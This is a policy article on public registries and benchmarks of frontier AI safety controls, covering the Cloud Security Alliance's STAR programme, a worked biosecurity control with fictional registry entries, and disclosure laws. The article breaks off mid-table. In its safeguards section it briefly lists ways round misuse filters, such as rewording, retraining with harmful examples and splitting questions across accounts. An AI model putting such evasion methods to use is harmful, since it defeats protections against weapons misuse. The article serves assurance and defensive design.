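# Third-Party Benchmarks and Public Registries of AI Safety Controls as a Basis for Assurance Markets

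## What control registries, benchmarks and assurance markets are

A control registry is a public list of the safeguards that organisations have in place, with the evidence for each safeguard and the name of whoever checked it. In artificial intelligence, the idea mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, and their safeguards against catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm that is hard to reverse, for example from an AI-aided biological weapon, a major cyberattack or the loss of human oversight over an AI system. Advocates hope that outsiders will use registries to compare developers, and that customers, insurers, investors and governments will then begin to demand independent checks and pay for them, creating a trade in checks known as an assurance market.

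### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from auditing, and a restaurant kitchen is enough to illustrate them. A *control* is a technical or organisational measure that serves to prevent, detect or limit a specified harm. In the kitchen it might be a fridge that stays below five degrees, together with the log in which a cook writes down the temperature twice a day. An AI developer's controls might include a filter that blocks requests for help with dangerous pathogens, or a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's files. (AI safety researchers also speak of "AI control" in a narrower sense, for methods of keeping a model from doing harm even if it works against its developer. The auditor's sense is the one that matters here.)

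*Assurance* is justified confidence in a claim, given to people who cannot check it themselves by someone who has checked it. The *assessor* is the independent person or body that tests or audits the controls, like a hygiene inspector who checks a restaurant's fridge on behalf of its diners. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the assessor's work into verification, which is confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which is measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation. The inspector verifies the cook's log by comparing it with the thermometer, and evaluates the kitchen by judging how clean it is. The paper defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based assessment by a qualified party, and its *assurance level* as the degree of confidence that its conclusions deserve, given its scope, access and methods. An inspector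 who can open every cupboard can support a stronger conclusion than one who only reads the log.

A *benchmark* is a common test or scoring scheme, like a single score sheet used for every restaurant in town. People in AI mostly use the word for tests of what a model can do, such as solving mathematics problems, but a benchmark of controls scores the safeguards. The control registry is like a public website where anyone can look up a restaurant's results. The *state of the art* is the best set of measures available at a given time. A *state-of-the-art report* periodically identifies those measures and gives the evidence for them, like a yearly trade guide to the best refrigeration and cleaning methods. Safeguards could earn full marks on an outdated benchmark and still fall well short of the current state of the art.

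Several other kinds of public list are also called registries, but they record different things. A model registry records which AI systems exist and who made them. An incident registry, such as the AI Incident Database, records harm after it happens. Brundage and colleagues checked whether their risk categories covered the database's 300 most recent entries. An auditor registry lists the people qualified to carry out audits. No such list exists yet for frontier AI in any settled form, though the same paper proposes an accreditation programme that could produce one.

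None of these can substitute for a registry of controls. A developer with no recorded incidents may have good controls or may have been lucky, and the rarer the harm, the less a clean record proves. The closest thing to a combined list is the "AI assurance tracker" that Brundage and colleagues propose, a public platform showing each frontier developer's stated policies, applicable regulations, incident reports, lead auditor and recent safety publications. It would help a buyer find out what a developer has promised and who audits it, but the items they name don't include individual controls.

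### The problem

A developer knows, or can find out, how good its safeguards are, but its customers don't know and mostly can't find out. Publishing more information helps only to a degree because, as Brundage and colleagues argue, many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential (an exact description of a filter also helps people evade it), and outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest. So a careful developer spends money on safeguards that outsiders can't distinguish from a rival's unsupported promises, which economists know as the problem of hidden quality. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that some sellers of AI services have resorted to unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover whatever the customer loses, to keep up their sales. An indemnity may reassure a customer who is worried about a lawsuit, but it offers little protection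 against a catastrophe because no company could pay for the losses.

### From registry to market

Under the proposed remedy, experts define controls, developers publish entries, outsiders compare developers, buyers ask for proof, and assessors earn fees for supplying it. Tomei and colleagues make the general case for the later steps. They argue that insurers, auditors, purchasing departments and investors all need reliable information about AI systems, and that one standard form of disclosure could serve all of them. Each step rests on assumptions, some much weaker than others.

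Defining controls assumes that experts know which measures lower the risk and can describe them precisely enough for two assessors to reach the same verdict. Cloud security experts can learn from a long history of break-ins, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so an AI safety control could be easy to audit and still do almost nothing to lower the risk.

A public registry depends on developers taking part and on what they can safely publish still being informative. When joining is voluntary, a missing entry is hard to interpret, because the company may have weak safeguards or may just not have bothered to join. This problem already affects the AI section of the STAR registry, the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of cloud and AI providers' security assessments. *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026), an opinion piece in Security Boulevard, pointed out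 that firms selling security tools for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) were absent, even though they offer to fill the same gaps that the Alliance's new controls address.

To compare developers, an outsider has to assume that the same entry means the same thing at two companies and that both entries are still true. The second assumption is hard to meet because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with explicit conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

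An assurance market also needs buyers who care about assurance. Cloud security offers a precedent in the STAR registry, which holds more than 3,400 assessments. According to Security Boulevard, purchasing teams use it to evaluate vendors, which spares each vendor from answering the same questionnaire for every customer. The article gives no figures for how often a listing decides a purchase, but reducing paperwork is a plausible reason for both sides to use a registry. In that case, though, customers are concerned with the security of their own data. It is much less clear whether they will ask the same questions about a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

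Tomei and colleagues offer a small model that helps to show what is at stake. The value of an AI investment to an investor who dislikes risk is

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns, and λ is the strength of the investor's dislike of risk. They let λ vary with I, the gap between what the developer knows and what the investor knows:

λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s · I)

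λ₀ is the investor's dislike of risk under full transparency, and s can be positive or negative. In an invented example with an expected return of 10, a spread of 4 and a λ₀ of 0.5, the investment is worth 8 under full transparency. Now suppose I is 1. If ignorance makes investors nervous (s = 0.5), the value drops to about 6.7, and the developer gains by disclosing. If it makes them careless (s = −0.5), the value rises to about 8.8, and disclosing costs the developer money. The paper associates low values of λ with AI hype cycles. So the incentive to disclose may be weakest during a boom, when developers are moving fastest.

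Another limitation is that E(X) covers only the investor's private returns. It excludes harm to outsiders unless someone, such as a court, makes the developer or its backers pay for it. Tomei and colleagues accept that market forces alone may not protect society adequately, and they present their mechanisms as a complement to regulation.

The last link, paying assessors, has a familiar household example in Underwriters Laboratories, the American testing organisation whose mark appears on electrical goods. Brundage and colleagues take it as evidence that companies will opt in and pay for certification if people avoid products without it. For AI the link assumes a sufficient supply of competent assessors, and also that the assessors stay honest when the company under examination pays the bill. Neither is secure yet. The same paper describes a field, as of late 2025, in which most evaluators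 had no more access than ordinary users and depended on developers' goodwill for anything beyond that, and sometimes for funding. (Its authors are not disinterested observers either. Several work for organisations that test AI systems or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.)

A state-of-the-art report would show which measures assessors have found to work. Experts could then use it to revise the definitions at the start of the chain, so that a safeguard rated excellent two years earlier becomes the minimum.

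### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that publishes security guidance and runs the STAR registry, has the most concrete programme for building all of this. On 29 April 2026 it launched the STAR for AI Catastrophic Risk Annex through the CSAI Foundation, a new charity that grew out of its AI safety work. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports long-horizon AI safety work, funds the annex. The Alliance's announcement, *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*, names the funder but not the amount.

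The Catastrophic Risk Annex extends the AI Controls Matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue of controls for AI systems. The catalogue contained 243 control objectives in 18 domains when the annex project began. Version 1.1 raised the number to 247, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). In its launch article, *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), the Alliance said it would identify the existing controls relevant to catastrophic risk, write new ones where there are gaps, and define the evidence and tests an independent assessor would need. The tests would examine running systems, for instance by checking whether anyone can bypass a required human approval or whether a kill switch still works under pressure.

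The Alliance has since described the timetable in two other places, and the three accounts do not quite match. The first later account is on the project's page, Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, as it stood at the end of July 2026. The second is in a press release of 5 August, in which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the launch of the initiative for a second time.

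| | Launch article, April 2026 | Project page, July 2026 | Press release, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the controls | June to September 2026 | 2026–2027 | First of three phases, no dates |
| Designing the tests | October to December 2026 | No separate stage | No separate phase |
| Pilots with real organisations | January to June 2027, with training for assessors | 2027 | Last of three phases, no dates |
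| Final product | July to December 2027: public registry entries, benchmarking and a "State of Catastrophic AI Risk Controls Report" | December 2027: a published, validated Annex | Controls validated through pilot audits |
| Group of experts | No mention | Convened and at work | "Will convene" |

Both dated versions give an end date of December 2027. The launch article scheduled the controls to be written by September 2026, but on the project page the writing continues into 2027, the year of the pilots. That could be sensible, since pilots tend to expose bad drafting, but it leaves less time for anything that depends on a finished text.

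The bigger difference is in the final product. The launch article includes registry entries, benchmarking and the report, but the two later accounts mention none of them. Neither account reports that the Alliance has dropped them, and short summaries leave things out, so they may still be planned. These parts would turn a list of controls into something a buyer could use to choose between developers. A project that ended with only a validated document would have completed the first step in the chain and tested it on a few volunteers.

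The foundations already exist. The AI Controls Matrix is in use, and on 22 June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance released *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), its guidance for companies that train models. The registry has taken AI entries since October 2025. Security Boulevard reported that Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk had submitted entries by May 2026. Those entries are based on the general matrix, not the Annex. Daniele Catteddu, the Alliance's chief technology officer, and John Yeoh, its chief scientific officer, lead the project, which also has a funder.

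At the launch, Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) noted that the announcement contained no specific text for the catastrophic-risk controls. The July page and the August press release contain none either, and neither names a pilot participant. As of August 2026, the new controls were at best in draft, and the tests, pilots, registry entries, comparisons and report were only planned.

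The Annex's ties to security vendors deserve watching. The Alliance presents the Annex as independent, non-commercial research, and a philanthropic grant gives it some distance from industry. But Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation* page lists the security companies Rubrik, Qualys and Zscaler alongside Coefficient Giving as underwriters of the foundation's mission. Rubrik is also the lead founding partner of the AI Resilience Center of Excellence, the Annex's one named stakeholder, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance Launches AI Resilience Center Of Excellence with Rubrik*. There is no sign that any vendor has shaped the controls to favour its own products, but a vendor would gain from a control that only products like its own could satisfy. Apart from the two co-leads, the project page names none of the experts writing the controls.

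## Writing controls that an outsider can check

The experts drafting the Annex must turn a feared event, such as an AI-aided biological attack, into a requirement that an assessor can mark as passed or failed. This takes six steps. The drafter describes a scenario, traces the path from it to the harm, and picks a point on that path where the company can intervene. The drafter then writes the control statement (what must be true at that point), specifies the evidence the assessor needs, and sets the pass criterion (the result required to pass).

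Developer A is an invented company that offers a hosted model. Customers send requests over the internet, and the model stays on the company's servers. Developer A must block practical help with biological weapons.

### From a fear to a point of intervention

A scenario should specify who gets help and with what, which "terrorists might use AI" does not. Executive Order 14110, which the US government has since revoked, was more specific. It listed among the dangers of powerful models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST, the US standards agency, quotes this phrase in draft guidance. It identifies a kind of person and compares what they can do with the model to what they could do without it. Developer A's scenario can be that someone with no specialist training uses the service to get past a step at which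 their attack would otherwise have failed.

The path to harm, in outline, is that this person opens an account, asks for help, gets a usable answer, obtains materials and carries out the attack. Developer A has no hold over the last two stages, but it can intervene at any of the earlier ones, or before them, when it trains the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, has published a report on the available safeguards that is fairly frank about their weaknesses:

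- Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, but vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge, and a user can paste the missing facts back into a request.
- They can train the model to refuse. Clever rewording gets round this, and a few dozen harmful examples can undo it if customers are able to retrain the model.
- They can run filters over requests and answers, though a user may split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts or spread it over several accounts.
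- They can check who the users are, at some cost to privacy and convenience.

Every layer misses some failures, so developers usually stack several. It therefore makes sense to write the control about the answer that reaches the user, since all the layers have acted by then.

Expert opinion gives some support to filtering inputs and outputs. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures. Between 51% and 84% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that such filtering would be effective. But the survey asked them to assume that each measure was legally required, well implemented and overseen by competent regulators, so the results don't show whether Developer A's own filter works.

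### The catalogues a drafter can start from

Nobody has to write controls from a blank page. Four existing catalogues are obvious places to look, though their compilers had quite different purposes.

| Catalogue | Size and structure | Purpose | Main shortfall for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with 320 assessment questions | Securing AI and cloud systems, and auditing them | Mostly general security; the Annex is supposed to add the rest |
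| MIT AI Risk Mitigation Database | 831 mitigations from 13 documents, in 4 categories and 23 subcategories | Mapping what people have proposed | Many entries name no risk |
| Frontier Model Forum report | 5 types of mitigation for 3 areas of risk | Describing developers' current practice | No company-level controls |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | 10 commitments, each divided into measures | Showing compliance with the EU's AI Act | Developers set their own risk thresholds |

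The AI Controls Matrix is the only one of the four with step-by-step instructions for auditors. It includes all of the Cloud Security Alliance's older cloud catalogue, so much of it covers things like door locks and encryption keys. These controls help somewhat even against catastrophe, because someone who steals a copy of a model can run it without its filters. The domain specific to model security has 13 controls.

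*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) compares the matrix with other frameworks and finds that 34% of its controls have no counterpart in the EU's AI Act. A drafter worried about catastrophic risk also needs to know which of the Act's requirements are missing from the matrix, and this figure doesn't show that.

The MIT database is the broadest of the four and the least auditable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tried using AI assistants to extract the entries, found that the assistants had invented some, and checked the results by hand. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) reports that the largest subcategories were testing and auditing, with 127 entries, and risk management, with 125. It warns that "risk management" covered so many different activities that companies could do almost anything and call it that. The database has very little on model alignment, the work of making a model's aims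 match human intentions. The paper recommends *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis et al., 2024) as a better model in one respect, because that catalogue ties each measure to the source of risk it addresses.

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to the six steps. Companies that sign it write scenarios, model the resulting risks, define measurable risk tiers and report their safeguards along with the known limitations. It doesn't set a common pass mark. The measure on safeguards requires them to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" but doesn't quantify "sufficiently".

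All four catalogues include filtering, limits on access and testing by people who try to break the safeguards. The MIT database drew on a late draft of the EU code and on the survey by Uuk and colleagues, so these three catalogues may be repeating one idea, and the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Existing control frameworks share a weakness in addressing loss of human oversight. The Cloud Security Alliance itself considers many existing controls too abstract to validate, too static to capture how a running system behaves and too narrow for failures that spread between systems. It plans new families of controls on autonomy, tool use and containment, and some of these should be testable. It is much harder to test whether a model has the aims its developer intended. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the field has no reliable way to measure how well alignment methods work,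 so a drafter can write a control statement for that risk but cannot yet set a convincing criterion for passing it.

### Three choices in drafting

A *prescriptive* control tells the company what to do, such as running a filter on every answer. An *outcome-based* control sets the result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. Prescriptive controls are easy to check, and small companies often prefer to be told what to buy, but these controls go out of date quickly, since this year's filter may be useless next year. Outcome-based controls stay relevant longer and are closer to what a customer wants to know, but somebody has to measure the outcome. When the final outcome would be a catastrophe, nobody can wait for it, so the drafter has to choose an earlier one, such as the answer that reaches the user.

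The AI Office's code uses both specific measures and general standards. For protecting models from theft, it lists security measures but lets a company substitute others that achieve the same objective if it justifies the change. For safeguards against misuse, it sets a general standard of robustness and gives examples. This division seems sensible because security engineers have long experience of protecting computer systems from theft, while methods for stopping a model from giving dangerous help are still changing.

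Drafters also have to choose between many narrow controls and a few broad ones. Narrow controls produce clearer verdicts and show where a company is weak, but they encourage people to judge safety by the number of controls met. A company that meets 240 of 247 controls may still be missing the most important one. Safeguards that pass separately can also fail when combined, which is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing them both individually and in combination. A broad control catches such failures but leaves more to the assessor's judgement. One workable arrangement is a single broad control for each scenario, with narrow ones underneath to help explain a failure.

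Controls also differ in what they apply to. A control on the model, like refusal training, is copied along with the model, although anyone who can retrain the model may be able to remove it. Controls on the deployed system cover the product customers use, but do not apply if someone runs a stolen copy elsewhere. Company-level controls govern decisions such as who may switch off a filter before a product launch. They are necessary, but they are also the easiest to satisfy with a well-written policy. Because Developer A keeps its model on its own servers, its main control should be on the deployed system, with company-level rules to stop staff from weakening it.

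### Developer A's control

A first attempt at a control might read: "Developer A filters inputs and outputs to prevent biological misuse, in accordance with its policies." Many real controls are worded this way. The matrix's output validation control, for example, calls for companies to block unwanted output "according to organisational policies and applicable laws and regulations". The Cloud Security Alliance's instructions for assessors, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), go further by calling for regular attempts to break the filter and measurements of how well it works, but they set no score at which it fails. If Developer A's policy blocked only requests containing the word "bioweapon", the company could comply fully with its control while stopping almost nobody.

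Here is a version that an outsider could check. The numbers are invented, and a real drafter would have to justify each one.

| Part | Developer A's control |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The service gives no user practical help with making, obtaining or using a biological weapon. Help is practical if it would get a person without specialist training past a step they could not manage with a search engine and textbooks. |
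| Scope | Every product, programming interface and customised version through which the public can reach the model, in every language the company supports. A separate control covers vetted researchers with fewer restrictions. |
| Evidence | A complete list of these routes; settings and logs showing that the safeguards ran on each; the test plan; all scored answers; known weaknesses. |
| Test | Outside testers send 300 dangerous requests that Developer A has never seen and 100 ordinary biology questions. They then spend 200 hours looking for ways round the safeguards. |
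| Pass criterion | Two biosecurity specialists, scoring separately, find no practical help in any of the 300 answers. At least 95 of the ordinary questions get a useful answer. No single method of evasion yields practical help on three different requests. |
| Validity | Six months. Any change to the model or its safeguards requires a new run of 300 unseen requests. |

The requirement no longer mentions filters. Developer A can use filters, refusal training, identity checks or a new method, and the assessor looks only at what gets through. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy* places those measures under several headings, so a company could fill in every heading without anyone testing how the measures work together. A definition of practical help also replaces the reference to company policy, so Developer A can't pass by lowering its own standard.

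The scope prevents the company from presenting only its best-protected product. An assessor should also verify the list of routes. For a related control on isolating AI tools, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to compare the company's inventory with its technical documentation and public announcements before choosing a sample. The same comparison would work for the list of routes.

Developer A can borrow from existing reporting rules for the evidence. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, including what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the result affected decisions. Those tests show whether a model could help an attacker at all, not whether its safeguards hold, but an assessor needs the same details for both. To guard against selective quotation, the AI Office's code calls for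 at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation. Developer A's control goes further and gives the assessor every scored answer.

The figure of 300 comes from a short calculation. Suppose the safeguards let through one dangerous request in a hundred. The chance that 300 independent requests would all fail to get help is then

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, so a clean run is fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 1%. With only 50 requests the chance would be about 61%, and a clean run would mean little. To support a rate below one in a thousand, the testers would need about 3,000 requests.

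The calculation holds only for requests like those in the test. The 200 hours of open-ended searching are included because a determined attacker won't stick to the specialists' list. The limit of three requests separates an occasional slip from a method that one person could find and share. Even so, a pass would show only that these testers found no such method in the time they had.

The safety control includes ordinary biology questions because without them Developer A could pass by refusing to discuss biology at all, then quietly loosen the safeguards when students and doctors complained. The validity rule also guards against loosening safeguards after passing. It could be expensive for a company that updates its model every week, so a real drafter would probably have to exempt trivial changes and define which changes count as trivial.

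### Signs of a bad control

A drafter can find many faults in a control before any audit. The simplest check is to give two assessors the same control and evidence and see whether they reach the same verdict. For example, one of the matrix's controls on AI agents reads in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." One assessor might accept a written list of forbidden actions, while another might insist on a technical barrier. The accompanying guidelines narrow the possible interpretations, but a company reading the control alone couldn't tell what it had to build.

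Another way to test a control is to ask whether a company with excellent documents and no working safeguards would pass. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, includes a requirement to "implement or document guardrails" against catastrophic misuse, according to the summary in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. If that wording is accurate, the "or" is a serious problem, because a company could satisfy the requirement by describing guardrails without implementing them. The matrix's control on audit policy has a milder form of the same problem. It requires companies to apply their policies as well as write them, but most of the suggested checks are of documents, signatures and training records.

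A control can also specify a tool when it should specify a result. In a catalogue of security controls, RAND, an American research organisation, recommends that companies "offer a bug bounty for jailbreaks", a reward for reporting ways round the safeguards. Bounties are a good idea, but a company could satisfy this control by offering fifty dollars, even if it received no reports. A better version would set a time limit for fixing each reported method and require a new test to show that the fix worked.

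These objections also apply to Developer A's control. Its weakest words are "practical help", since two specialists may honestly disagree about what a beginner could manage with a textbook. Developer A could measure this disagreement by having both specialists score the same trial answers before the real test. If they disagreed on one answer in five, the definition would need more work before a score from the real test was worth publishing.

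## What a registry entry records and what it withholds

Suppose the two specialists agree well enough, the test goes ahead and Developer A passes. A registry that recorded only "passed" would be of little use to a customer, who still wouldn't know which version of the model the testers attacked, how hard they tried or who paid them. A fuller entry could look like this (every detail is fictional, including the assessor):

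| Field | Developer A's entry |
|---|---|
| Control | The public service gives no user practical help with making, obtaining or using a biological weapon. |
| Risk | Someone without specialist training gets past a step at which their attack would otherwise have failed. |
| Model version | Model A 4.2, with the safeguard settings of 11 January 2027. |
| Deployment | Chat website, phone app, programming interface and customised versions, in all 14 supported languages. Excludes the service for vetted researchers and use by Developer A's own staff. |
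| Implementation status | In operation on all four routes since 18 January 2027. |
| Type of evidence | The assessor's own tests; settings and logs from all four routes; two specialists' scores for every answer. |
| Test result | Pass, with 2 failures in 1,000 attempts: 0 in 300 unseen requests and 2 in 700 attempts during 200 hours of open-ended searching. 97 of 100 ordinary biology questions got a useful answer. |
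| Assessor and funding | Assessor B, which has no other business with Developer A. Developer A paid a fixed fee in advance. |
| Assurance level | Moderate. The assessor saw settings and logs but had no access to the model's files. |
| Date and expiry | Testing ended on 26 February 2027. The entry expires on 26 August 2027. |
| Events that void the entry | A change to the model or its safeguards without a new run of 300 unseen requests; a new public route to the model; a confirmed case of practical help reaching a user; a missed deadline for a fix. |
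| Known exceptions | A single method of evasion caused both failures and still works. Fix due by 30 April 2027. |
| Incidents | None confirmed from 18 January to 26 February 2027, according to Developer A's log, which the assessor read. |
| Withheld | The test requests, the evasion method and the design of the filters, because they would help an attacker. Assessor B has seen all three. Developer A will publish an outline of the evasion method once a new test shows that the fix works. |

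### What goes wrong without each field

Each registry entry should name the risk its control addresses. Otherwise, a company with forty entries on passwords and none on pathogens would seem to be doing better than Developer A, whose one entry concerns a risk people fear.

If a registry entry omits the model's version number, customers will assume last year's test applies to this year's model, and if it omits which deployment was tested, they may assume a test of the chat website applies to an unfiltered API. Listing the exclusions also lets a laboratory that uses the service for vetted researchers see that the result doesn't apply to it.

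Implementation status has its own row because companies interpret the question very differently. In the Cloud Security Alliance's older questionnaire for cloud services, some providers answered yes about controls they planned to introduce later, while others in the same position answered no. The entry also gives the type of evidence, because a "yes" can rest on anything from a written policy to a month of hostile testing.

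The test result should include the number of attempts, since 2 failures in 20 would be alarming. It also helps to know where the failures came from. In Developer A's case both came from the open-ended search, and from a single method. The control allows a method to work on two requests but not on three, so one more success would have meant a fail, and a reader who saw only the word "pass" would never know how close it was. (How far anyone can compare the figure with another developer's depends on who chose the attempts and how hard they tried.)

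The assessor's name lets a reader look up its track record. The payment terms show whether the assessor stood to lose money by reporting a failure. Assessor B keeps its fee whatever it reports, though it may still hope for repeat business. The entry also gives the assurance level, because "independently assessed" could mean only a few hours of reading policies.

An expiry date ensures that forgotten entries lapse. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments keep registries of frontier models and that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Models change much faster than that, so the events that void an entry probably matter more than the date. But the developer is usually the first to know about such an event, and it loses its entry by reporting it. The registry would need someone else to watch at least for new versions and new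 products, which are public anyway.

Companies would most like to leave the exceptions and incidents fields blank. A blank could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody looked, so the sample entry lists the period covered and who read the log. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers also report near misses and cases where their internal procedures didn't work.

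### The STAR registry

The nearest working model is the STAR registry, which opened in 2011, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Program for AI*. It started slowly, and only four providers had submitted self-assessments when Dark Reading published *Vetting The Security Of Cloud Service Providers* in the registry's early days. The total reached 1,000 in September 2020, according to the Alliance's press release *CSA Security Trust Assurance and Risk (STAR) Registry Reaches Significant Milestone*, and the Alliance reported 1,500 in November 2021. The current figure of more than 3,400 dates from at least February 2025, so it may be out of date. Given this history, a thin AI section after one year is weak evidence of how large it will become.

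Cloud services can enter the registry of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* at two levels. At Level 1, a provider answers a questionnaire about its own controls and publishes the answers. Level 2 adds an audit by an outside firm. The program describes the same two levels for AI services, with a questionnaire that follows the AI Controls Matrix.

Companies can also submit their answers to Valid-AI-ted, an automated check that uses a language model to grade them for completeness, clarity and governance maturity (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). The tool relies on the company's own account of itself, so a well-written false answer could presumably pass. When the Alliance introduced the check for cloud services, the announcement, *CSA Names Google Cloud as First Company to Be Valid-AI-ted*, explained that the scores go privately to the company. Alliance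 members can resubmit as often as they like, and other companies can do so up to ten times. This probably improves the answers, but the public sees only a badge, which doesn't show how many attempts a company needed to pass.

When STAR for AI Level 2 opened in November 2025, a company needed a questionnaire that had passed this check and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. An accredited outside body issues the certificate after examining how the company manages AI, including who is responsible for the risks. Neither this examination nor the software's grading of the company's description of its controls required anyone to attack a safeguard. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), companies could also answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if they documented the gaps and set a date for fixing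 them. That seems reasonable, provided that readers don't take a "yes" to mean the control has no gaps.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company no longer needs ISO/IEC 42001 to reach Level 2. It can start from ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security, or from SOC 2, a type of report in which accountants examine a service company's controls. Every route still includes the graded questionnaire. The alliance's submission guide, *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026), requires the auditor to submit the certification, which should make it harder for a company to exaggerate what the audit covered. But "Level 2" can now refer to audits of quite different things, so a buyer has to check which route each company took.

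Microsoft and Zendesk, a customer-service software company, were the first to reach Level 2. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Microsoft 365* includes a cloud questionnaire, a graded AI questionnaire and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, each with its creation or renewal date. The listing covers services from Exchange email to the Copilot assistant and "other branded services". It does not include AI model names, test results, expiry dates or a source of funding. The attached documents may contain some of this information, but a buyer would have to read through hundreds of answers to find it.

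Frontier developers have published less. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) praised Anthropic as an early leader when it posted its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in October 2025. In March 2026, the CSA's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) showed that certificate under the heading "STAR Level 2". By 1 December, the CSA was showing it under "Partner Entries", a section for other bodies' certificates (companies have also been able to display an AIUC-1 certificate since June 2026; Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Anthropic's listing still had no AI questionnaire. The label changed while the evidence remained the same certificate, which is a good reason to publish the evidence along with the level.

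OpenAI's entry shows why expiry matters. In late August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) contained one cloud self-assessment from June 2025, labeled "Deprecated" because OpenAI had not updated it in time. The Alliance adds that the label doesn't necessarily mean the company fails to comply. In November, the Alliance's overview page, *Listings for OpenAI* (2024), had no such label. OpenAI may have renewed the assessment by then, but a buyer couldn't tell from the overview alone because it gives no assessment date.

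The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Google Cloud Platform* (2017) contained three cloud assessments and no AI assessments in August 2026. A customer comparing these listings for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would therefore have found no answers from any of them about AI controls, let alone about biological weapons. A registry listing doesn't show that a company has answered questions about AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Cosmic AI* (2026), which covers a service that resells access to other companies' models, contains only the general cloud questionnaire.

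Full questionnaires are hard to use too. In one experiment, researchers gave 44 students 40 minutes to choose between two real cloud providers for an imaginary bank, using the providers' published answers. About 68% picked the provider that two security experts preferred, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Nearly all the successes above chance came from two small groups, while the largest group, of 26 students, split about evenly. On average, the students were lukewarm about whether the questionnaires made comparison easier.

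Some of the difficulty came from the answers themselves. When asked whether they gave customers a certain document, some providers that did so on request answered yes, and others answered no. The experiment tested only whether people could understand the answers, and there seems to be no comparable public study of whether the answers were accurate.

### What developers already have to disclose

The law requires developers to record some of the missing information. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to frontier developers and places extra duties on large ones. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must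 also cover how they protect unreleased models and govern their own use of them.

A transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report includes the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

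Other information goes only to the state. The California Legislature's bill sets up a confidential channel for large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if death or injury may be imminent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A registry therefore can't rely on them to fill its incident field, although they may become the most useful record of failures.

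Companies that sign the EU AI Office's Code of Practice disclose more detail, but less of it reaches the public. They send the AI Office a Model Report on the risks they found, their safeguards and their reasons for thinking the model safe enough to release. They also describe the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, much like Developer A's list of voiding events. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

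The EU is also setting up a mostly public database of high-risk AI systems. It lists systems by use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and gives the provider, the purpose and the details of any certificate. A general-purpose model doesn't get its own entry, so little in the database would be useful for a frontier registry except the format.

| Field | STAR for AI | SB 53 | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
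| Control and risk | General controls from the matrix | Public framework | To the AI Office |
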